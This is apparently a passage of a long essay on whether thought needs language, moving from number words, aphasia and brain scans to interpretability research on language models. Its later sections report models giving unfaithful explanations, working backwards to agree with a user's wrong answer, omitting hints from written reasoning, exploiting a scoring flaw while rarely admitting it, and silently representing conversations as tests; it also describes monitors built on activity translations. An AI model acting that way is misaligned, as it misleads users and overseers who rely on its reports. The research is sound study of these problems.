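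Pyers and Senghas had made a bolder claim in 2009 about understanding other minds. They showed deaf signers a picture story in which a character puts an object away and someone else moves it while he is gone. The signers then chose the picture that finished the story. A person who understands that others can hold a *false belief* will choose the picture in which the character looks where he left the object. Most hearing children can do this by about age five.

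Many of the older signers, adults with jobs and friends, chose the wrong picture. They also used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", when describing short films of people making mistakes. The younger signers used more of these signs and did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more mental-state signs, and they also improved on the picture task. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning the language caused the improvement, because the older signers had already had decades of social life without it.

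In 2017 Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola reported that adult home signers also did badly on false-belief tests that involved very little language. This makes it less likely that the older signers had simply misunderstood the instructions.

The picture task may have measured something narrower than the idea of a belief. To choose the right ending, a person must set aside what he knows about where the object is, and practice at talking about thoughts may help with that. In some experiments, babies of about 15 months look longer when a person searches for an object in its new place, although she could not know it had moved. This would suggest some grasp of false belief before language, but other researchers have had trouble repeating these results, so they are weak evidence. The signers' improvement over two years is better evidence, but it came from a few people, and no experimenter decided who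 learned the signs.

Words such as "think" could also help either by giving people the idea that others have beliefs, or by letting people talk about beliefs and so learn the unobservable reasons for others' odd behavior. Both would fit the acquisition claim.

### Which concepts need words

The vocabulary claim covers everything that people think, so one clear counterexample refutes it. Chinese speakers can tell apart containers that share a name, babies distinguish tight fits from loose ones before they know any verbs, and home signers invent gestures for things they already want to tell their families. Evidence that the Pirahã have no concept of exactly seven would show only that the claim holds for seven, not that it holds for all thought.

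The acquisition claim is only about some concepts, so one good example is enough to support it. The best example by far is exact numbers above about four. Several independent groups of people who cannot count have trouble with these numbers, and people who learn to count late get better with them. The evidence on false belief is promising but comes from far fewer people. The evidence on left and right is weak, because animals can tell them apart without words.

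For numbers, "words" has to include more than spoken words. The homemade finger signs in Nicaragua worked as well as the conventional ones. Children in India who learn to calculate by picturing an abacus can add long columns of numbers largely by moving imaginary beads. These methods all use a fixed series of symbols, one for each quantity, and number words are only the most familiar kind.

Carey's account did not explain how people first counted past four, when there was no list to learn. Frank's tests of the Pirahã suggest an answer. A person who can pair balloons with spools can also pair sheep with notches on a stick, or with parts of the body. The Oksapmin of New Guinea count by touching 27 points in a fixed order, from one thumb up the arm, across the face and down the other side. Whoever first did something like this needed only the idea of one point for each thing, and the name of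 the seventh point could later come to mean seven.

If so, step 2 of the argument from coinage is false of "seven", as it was partly false of Kepler's *vis motrix*. The argument's conclusion still holds for numbers, for a different reason. At one time nobody had number words, and then some people invented them. Their language did not stop them from arriving at number concepts, even though they may well have been unable to form those concepts until they had something to count with.

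## From 2005: reasoning in people who have lost language, and in the brain

People may need number words, or symbols like them, to learn to think of exactly seven. The best evidence on whether they still need the words afterwards comes from adults who learned a language and then lost it. A stroke or other damage to the left side of the brain can cause *aphasia*, leaving a person barely able to speak, write or understand sentences. Romanes mentioned in 1887 that people with aphasia may still be able to reason, and psychologists have since tested this in some of them.

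### Three men who could calculate

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties, S.A., S.O. and P.R., who all had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. S.O. had been a university professor and was very good at mathematics.

In one test, each man heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between two pictures, one of which showed the lion killing the man. The same words can describe either picture, so the men needed grammar to choose correctly. All three did no better than chance.

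Arithmetic has similar pairs. The problems 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers, and only their order shows that the second answer is negative. The men solved 112 of 120 subtractions of this kind.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture for a spoken sentence (guessing gives 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Picture for a written sentence (guessing gives 50) | 42/100 | 43/100 | 49/100 |
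| Naming pictures aloud | 0/60 | 0/60 | 1/60 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Subtraction in reversed pairs | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Problems with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

Brackets in arithmetic work rather like a clause inside a sentence. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. Only 7 of the men's 52 mistakes on problems with brackets were of this kind, so they usually understood the structure even when they got the answer wrong.

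Varley's team presented the problems in numerals, which Müller would have counted as words. But the men were not translating them into English. S.A. understood numerals perfectly, but he picked the right numeral only 46% of the time when he heard a number between 20 and 100. He would have made far more mistakes in arithmetic if he had been calculating in English number words. His arithmetic may still have depended on a written notation, much as some deaf adults in Nicaragua depended on finger signs.

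### Finding a person's language areas

Researchers can also test whether healthy people use language while they think, by scanning their brains with functional MRI. The scans detect changes in blood oxygen, which show roughly where the brain is working harder. The exact position of the language areas differs from person to person, so researchers first locate them in each volunteer. The volunteer reads ordinary sentences and then strings of made-up words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". Both tasks involve recognising letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language areas. They respond to speech, writing and signing, both when people understand language and when they produce it.

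*Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* located the language areas by comparing sentences with equations. That suits a study of how people think about illness, but it would leave out any area that responds equally to sentences and equations, so it could not show whether people use their language areas for mathematics. Comparing sentences with made-up words avoids this problem.

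### Language as a tool for communication

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language does not give rise to thought. They describe people with severe aphasia who can reason about causes, find their way around and work out what somebody else believes. In healthy people, the brain's language areas are largely inactive while they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's minds.

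They also argue that some people reason poorly despite intact language, for instance after certain brain injuries. This does not count against determinism, which is the claim that language limits thought, not that intact language guarantees good reasoning.

Fedorenko and her colleagues also argue that languages are well suited to communication. Common words tend to be short, for example, and speakers tend to keep related words close together. Noam Chomsky has long argued that ambiguity gets in the way of communication, and so is a sign that language is mainly for thinking. They reply that thoughts don't seem ambiguous, much as Pinker argued about the word "spring", and that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear. Even if language did develop for communication, people might still think with it, just as they can do sums with a pen made for writing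 letters.

### Logic without language

Logic is a natural place to look for thinking in words, because people usually write out arguments as sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 healthy adults, who each did at least one of three tasks:

- *Finding a rule.* People saw that 5 7 became 7 5 7, and that 6 8 became 8 6 8, and had to work out what 8 4 2 would become. (The answer is 2 4 8 4 2.) After eight problems the researchers showed them the rule, and they applied it to two more lists.
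- *Judging an argument.* An easy argument has this form: "If the box is heavy, it isn't empty. The box is heavy. So it isn't empty." A harder one begins in the same way but continues: "The box is empty. So it isn't heavy." Half the arguments used made-up words.
- *Finding the odd one out* among four geometric patterns. Some sets required reasoning, and people could solve others at a glance.

The table shows how much more strongly the language areas responded to the first condition in each pair than to the second.

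| Comparison | Extra response (% change in signal) | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 1.55 | less than 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder and easier arguments | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder and easier patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule raised activity in the language areas a little, but it was no higher than when people read made-up words. The result for arguments is harder to interpret, because people had to read the sentences, which kept the language areas active throughout. Someone who believes that people reason in sentences could say that they did so equally for easy and hard arguments. But the hard arguments took longer and led to more mistakes, and it would be odd if that extra difficulty had no effect on the areas doing the reasoning.

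Finding rules and comparing patterns instead engaged the *multiple demand network*, frontal and parietal areas active during many kinds of difficult task. The harder arguments engaged a separate set of frontal and parietal areas. Studies of brain damage also suggest that reasoning depends on areas outside the language network. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) links such reasoning to the right side of the brain, whereas the language areas are usually on the left.

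Kean and her colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A., who was 78 and apparently the man Varley had tested two decades earlier, and G.S., who was 50. Neither could reliably understand who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test of completing patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. That would put S.A. in roughly the top 1% and G.S. in the top 4%.

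G.S. also drew diagrams of some of the rules, such as reversing the list. According to the McGovern Institute, where Kean did the research, the patients could convey rules by gesture or sketch. This is like circumlocution, since G.S. found another way to convey an idea he could not put into a sentence. That makes him a possible counterexample to the sentence claim, which the students with the paper figures could not be.

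Whether G.S. refutes the sentence claim depends on what "their language" means. If his language is the English of the people around him, he does not refute it, because English has a sentence for every rule he found. But a determinist who takes this view has to explain how sentences that G.S. can neither produce nor understand could limit what he can think. If his language is the one he can use, the sentence claim is false of him. If having a language means being able to use it, he is also strong evidence against the no-language claim.

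### What the critics dispute

Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, accept that language has its own brain network but deny that this makes thought independent of language. They point out that hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss, even though seeing is not a linguistic process. They also cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse than others on nonverbal reasoning, or had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

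Many people with aphasia also have trouble with numbers. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that some participants were good at reading, writing and counting numbers, while two were severely impaired. *Beyond language* finds that calculation is the most impaired number skill in people with one progressive form of aphasia.

Kean and her colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas that support other abilities, and that a stroke can damage both. This is a good answer to the question of whether language is *necessary*. If one man can reason without grammar, grammar is not necessary for that reasoning, however many other patients lose both. But it does not show that language makes no difference, because nobody knows whether S.A. and G.S. would have scored higher before their injuries. Lupyan and his colleagues do not claim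 that people think in words, so their position is closer to linguistic relativity and the acquisition claim than to strong determinism.

In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. He could say that S.A. still has the system that builds thoughts and has lost only its connection to words. Varley and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that one mental system handles structure for both language and mathematics and that aphasia cuts it off from words but not from numerals. If so, something like grammar survives in these men, but it is not English, which they can barely use. This reply therefore defends mentalese rather than the view that a person's own language limits thought.

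Other critics question the brain scans. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a study of native signers, found that a reasoning task activated left frontal and temporal regions usually linked to language. But the parts of the left frontal lobe that handle language lie next to parts that respond to any difficult task, so activity there could come from either unless researchers first locate each person's language areas. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) mentions Murphy and Woolnough's broader complaint that this research relies too heavily on functional MRI. The method is slow, and Kean and her colleagues accept that it could miss a brief use of language. The patients are better evidence on this point, because someone who has lost most of their language cannot use it even briefly.

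### The words that remain

None of these men had lost language completely. All three of Varley's patients matched 60 or 61 of 66 spoken words to pictures and could often tell whether two words meant the same thing. S.A. could write the names of 24 out of 60 pictured objects. These cases are therefore weaker evidence against the vocabulary claim than against the sentence claim, because a determinist can say that the men were thinking with the words they still understood.

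Single words would not help them much, however. To find the rule that turns 5 7 into 7 5 7, a person has to work out how the parts of one list relate to the parts of the other. Understanding "five", "seven" and "backwards" without being able to combine them is not enough to describe that rule.

The language areas may also keep working after a stroke. *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex* reports that 70 people with aphasia activated much the same areas as healthy people when they judged the meanings of words. Patients with milder aphasia might therefore be reasoning with what is left of their language network, which is why Kean's team looked for people with very severe aphasia, who are rare. The healthy volunteers also help to address this worry, because their language was intact and they hardly used it for these tasks.

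### Inner speech

Many people say they think in words because they hear themselves doing it. When the psychologist Russell Hurlburt asked people to note what was in their minds each time a beeper sounded, most reported inner speech more than half the time. In the Nautilus interview *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* (2026), Fedorenko argued that inner speech cannot be crucial to complex thought, because a fair number of people report having none.

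Researchers dispute whether such people exist. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found in 2024 that people who reported little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* accepts these results but denies that they show anyone lacks inner speech entirely. Fedorenko's case does not depend on such people, because S.A. and G.S. solved the puzzles even though they could not have talked themselves through them in sentences. Galton's reply to Müller applies to everyone else: if a smell can accompany a thought without being what the thought consists of, a sentence can too.

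Experiments that keep people from talking to themselves are less clear. English speakers estimate instead of counting when they have to repeat speech aloud. Kean and her colleagues object that repeating syllables mainly occupies the brain areas used to plan and hear speech, which are separate from the language areas. If so, these experiments show that people count by silently reciting a list, but not that they need grammar or word meanings to count.

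### What logic puzzles can stand for

Kean told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, that her findings concern formal logical reasoning in adults. The evidence is strongest for this kind of thought because researchers can test people with severe aphasia only on tasks that can be explained without sentences, such as sums, patterns and lists. These are also the tasks that people are most likely to manage without language. Kean's team, for example, could not give S.A. and G.S. the written arguments.

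Nobody has an equally good way to test whether S.A. can wonder if a promise he made years ago still binds him, though he may well be able to. Patients who can tell what another person believes are thinking about more than shapes and numbers, but a task that tests this still has to make sense without much explanation. One clear case of thought without language refutes the claim that thought is impossible without it. A determinist can still claim that some kinds of thought need sentences, as long as they say which ones and how to check.

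The results also leave open what people think *in*. Kean and her colleagues list several possibilities, including mental models of a situation, stored templates of familiar events and abstract symbols. In the Nautilus interview, Fedorenko said the field's best guess is that much human thought resembles pieces of computer code. This is a modern version of mentalese. The scans help to rule out English, but they do not show that thought has the form of a code.

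### Learning first, losing later

S.A., S.O., P.R. and G.S. all spoke English for decades before their injuries. If words are a scaffolding for thought, as Romanes believed, these men lost language only after it had helped them develop their ability to think. Varley and her colleagues accept that number words may help children acquire number concepts, and Kean and her colleagues say their study does not address how people learn to reason.

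Lupyan and his colleagues point out that adults with aphasia can usually still understand other people's beliefs, although home signers struggle to do so. The acquisition claim predicts this pattern for a concept that people learn through language and can then use without it.

Fedorenko and her colleagues doubt that children depend on language in this way. They cite evidence that young children already have language areas separate from those for other kinds of thinking, and they note that deaf children with little access to language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some abilities develop late. But the scans covered children of about four and older, who already know many words. By that age, the American children Carey studied had usually been reciting the number list for a year or more. Fedorenko and her colleagues list what the language areas do before children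 acquire language as an open question, because it is hard to get toddlers to lie still for a scan.

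## Language models: do their words show what they represent?

Brain scans show roughly where in the brain thinking happens, but not what the thoughts consist of. Researchers can look much more closely at a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can record every number the program computes, change some of them and run it again. This lets them check whether what a model writes matches what goes on inside it.

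### What a model has besides words

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers.
2. It revises these lists in a few dozen successive steps, called layers. Some revisions copy information from one token's list to another's, so the list for the last token comes to reflect the whole text.
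3. From the final version of that last list, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
4. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and starts again.

The lists of numbers are the model's *internal activity*. Companies train a model by having it predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and adjusting it when it predicts badly. Nobody decides what the numbers should stand for. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers, such as a pattern that appears whenever a text is about Texas.

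Whether any of this is thought depends on the definition of thought, as it did in Müller's dispute with Galton. Comparing a model's words with what it represents requires only a modest definition of representation. On this definition, a model represents Texas if some pattern in its activity correlates with Texas and the model uses that pattern to reach its answers. Researchers can test the second condition by changing the pattern and checking whether the answer changes to match.

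A model could meet both conditions without understanding Texas as a Texan does, and without being conscious of anything. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) address the separate question of consciousness.

### Which strands of the argument apply

The argument from origins does not apply to a language model. A model learns from text that people have already written, so almost every word it uses is older than it is. Its writing about electrons is no evidence of whether the idea can come before the word.

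The argument from circumlocution may apply to language models. Models that process images can, like people, describe the unnamed paper figures in matching games well enough to succeed. But step 6 of the argument is that a person who sets out to describe an idea must already have it in mind. A model picks one token at a time, so it might put together a description without first having an idea to describe. It has also been trained on many descriptions written by people. To find out whether step 6 is true of a model, researchers have to examine its internal activity before it produces the words.

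### Texas and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where they work. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It may have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it may just have learned to associate "Dallas", "state" and "capital" with "Austin".

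They built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million patterns that are easier to interpret, and traced which patterns strengthened which. Between Dallas and Austin they found patterns for Texas, a word that is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the Texas patterns with those for California in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain that answer. The simplified copy also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the direct route and the route through Texas at once.

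Another experiment bears directly on step 6. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers weakened these patterns and strengthened one for "green", the second line was likely to end in "green". The change worked only when they made it at the line break.

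So a model's activity can represent something specific before the model writes the words that lead up to it. But Texas and the rabbit both have names. The patterns for them were unspoken, but that doesn't make them wordless, and Müller would probably have called them "half-vanished words". The evidence is also selective. Lindsey and his colleagues found signs of planning in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

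### One idea in several languages

If a model's internal activity were just unspoken English or French, it should differ when the model reads the same question in each language. Lindsey and his colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same patterns of activity represented smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, while other patterns determined the language of the answer. Anthropic reported that the proportion of patterns shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one.

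Lindsey and his colleagues found that English serves as a kind of default in language models, and in 2025 Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar reported that models make key decisions in a form closest to English whatever language they are using. This is probably because English makes up much of their training text. A determinist could argue from these findings that models translate everything into English, and the findings give that view some support. But a form closest to English need not be English, and a pattern that responds to *petit* as well as "small" isn't an English word. The findings show at most that English has strongly influenced a representation that several languages share.

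The language of a question can still affect how well a model answers it. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model has to say what finally happens if the toaster heats. They also wrote each chain in reverse order, so that this one begins with the aroma. English writers often put the effect first, but Chinese writers seldom do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models and each model's approximate size in billions of parameters.

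| Model | English, cause first | English, effect first | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Mistral, 7 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 32 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5, 72 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

The smallest Qwen model, which Wang, Zhang and their colleagues studied in most detail, got 58 more of the 400 Chinese chains wrong when the effect came first. It gave too much weight to the opening phrase there, as if that had to be the cause. They take this as a sign that models absorb the reasoning habits that go with each language.

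The four larger Qwen models had no such trouble, and did slightly better in Chinese when the effect came first. The small model's difficulty is therefore probably due to limited training on a rare word order. The difficulty fits linguistic relativity better than determinism, since even that model got most of the reversed Chinese chains right.

Wang, Zhang and their colleagues also found that the small model's activity became similar in its last layers whichever version of a chain it had read. They took this to mean that successful reasoning leads to a shared representation. But they compared only pairs of versions that the model had answered correctly, so they cannot tell whether the activity would have been less similar after a mistake.

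In a newer study, Wang and colleagues compared how two computer models related words to each other in 81 languages. These relations were more similar across languages for meanings such as numbers, time and tools than for nature and movement. The researchers gave the models single words without sentences, so the results concern how the words in each language relate to each other. They did not test reasoning, and the results do not show whether a model would reach different conclusions in different languages.

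### New words for a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried adding words to Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, in this way:

1. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and gave it the list of numbers belonging to an ordinary word, either "accurate" or "single".
2. They collected answers to 700 questions that all had something in common, such as being one sentence long.
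3. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to each question, with the new token in the gap.
4. They adjusted the new token's numbers until the model tended to produce such answers, and changed nothing else in the model.

They then asked the model what the new word meant. In one method, it listed synonyms. In the other, it answered twelve open questions, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed its answers into a description. They tested a synonym or description by substituting it for the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way, much as Lantz and Stefflre tested descriptions of colours, except that here the model was using its own description.

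The table shows the results for 100 new questions. A score of 0 means the model answered as it normally does, and 100 means its answers matched the training examples. For example, its normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 means its answers averaged about two sentences.

| What the new word asks for | New word | Long description | First synonym |
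|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Using the word "like" a lot | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 |

Because nothing in the model changed except the new word, the model must already have been able to write flattering or one-sentence answers, and the word only triggers them. The long descriptions also worked far better than the synonyms, as we would expect if the model, like a person, can express in several words what no single word captures.

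There is reason to doubt that the model was looking inward to describe what the word meant. Gemini may have based its descriptions on how the model answered, such as with obvious flattery, as well as on what the model wrote about the word. Hewitt and his colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

The synonyms may also show where the new words started. The words for flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" all began with the numbers for "single". The model's synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled" for flattery, "small" and "tiny" for wrong answers, and "solitary" and "lone" for using "like". All of these are plausibly related to "single", and most have little to do with the behavior the new word had come to produce.

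The seven concepts in the table don't fill lexical gaps, because English already has words or short phrases for them. A harder test used a property with no everyday name: a stronger Gemini model would assign the answer a higher probability than a reference answer. With a new word for this property, 67% of Gemma's answers had it, compared with 28% when the researchers instead put five examples in the prompt. Short answers often have this property, so the word may have partly meant "short". But it didn't mean only that, because when the model had to combine the property with using more numbers, only 4% of its answers were short.

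The researchers chose the concepts, and the model could read the new words but not write them, so it still did not coin a word.

More surprisingly, in an early trial Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the new word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and his colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should contain less, so this use of "lack" may not be entirely private to machines. But people can misread a model that uses an English word in a sense they don't expect, just as they could misunderstand Davidson's friend if he said "yawl" and meant a ketch.

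### Unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a method for listing the words that a model's activity makes it inclined to write, whether or not it writes them. They calculate how a small change in the activity at a given layer would change the chance of each token appearing, now or later in the text. They average this over a thousand prompts to separate what the activity generally makes the model inclined to say from what it leads the model to say in one text. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, can then turn the model's activity at any moment into a ranked list of words.

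Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", and wrote only the numbers. As it counted, a lens used to read patterns in its internal activity listed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The paper adds that Claude can report what these patterns contain when asked, but is less able to report the rest of its activity.

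These results don't show that models think in words, because the lens is designed to find patterns associated with a token and could hardly have found anything else. Its basic version can't find a concept that takes several tokens to express, or one that has no name, so its failure to find such concepts isn't evidence for the vocabulary claim. Most of the patterns in a model's activity also lie outside the set that the lens picks out.

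Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed that set. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many simple inferences, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. This is the reverse of what happened to S.A., the man with aphasia who could hardly speak but found most of the rules in Kean's puzzles. Fedorenko argues that language and thought are separate in the human brain. In this model they are at least separate enough that a fluent sentence does not show that the model is using the representations it needs to reason about the subject. The model may still represent the subject in some other, less flexible way that the suppression did not affect.

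Words also influence these representations. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "honest", its behaviour largely went back to what it had been before the training. So training a model to say something can change what it represents when it isn't saying it. This is closer to linguistic relativity than to determinism, because it shows that words influence what a model represents, not that they limit it.

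### When the explanation does not match

Galton said that he solved problems first and translated the results into English afterwards. A language model's explanation of its own work may match that work less closely than his translations did. Lindsey and his colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its activity estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. When they asked how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, and it is how people explain addition in the text the model learned from, but it is not the method the model used.

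In a second case, the user asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model could not work out the cosine. It worked backwards from the user's 4 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. Anyone who read only the written steps would think the model had calculated the cosine and happened to agree with the user.

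In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this kind of thing happens in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

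Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

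These tests show that something influenced the answer but was missing from the text. So we can't infer from a word's absence that nothing corresponding to it affected the answer. The tests don't show how the model represented the influence, or whether it represented it *as* an influence. People can also be swayed by a professor's opinion without noticing.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that observers can learn less from the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding gives a rate comparable to Chen's 25%, since a model that needs fewer written steps is not necessarily hiding a hint. But both suggest that newer models put a smaller share of their work into words.

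### Putting activity into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces lists of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead turn a model's activity into whole sentences. They train two copies of the model together. The first describes a moment of activity, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Both are rewarded for how close the reconstruction comes.

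This method uses circumlocution, so it can describe things that a list of single words would miss. It also suggests a way to test the sentence claim on a model. If some of the activity could not be expressed in any sentence, the reconstruction should always have some error. But the error might also come from a description that was too brief or from incomplete training, so an imperfect match would not prove that anything was inexpressible.

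The training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The lookout and the shepherd can settle on any code that gets the right gate guarded, and the two copies could likewise, in principle, come to use "lack" to mean brevity, or something stranger. This is less likely because they start out as models that already write ordinary English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative as training went on, in all three Claude models they studied. For example, they gave a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method also found cases in which the model's activity represented a conversation as a test although its text never mentioned one. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods, which matters because a description can read plausibly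 and still be wrong.

In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's workings has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on these translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. In a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that the Jacobian lens identifies intermediate steps such as Texas more reliably when it leaves out the noisiest activity in averaging.
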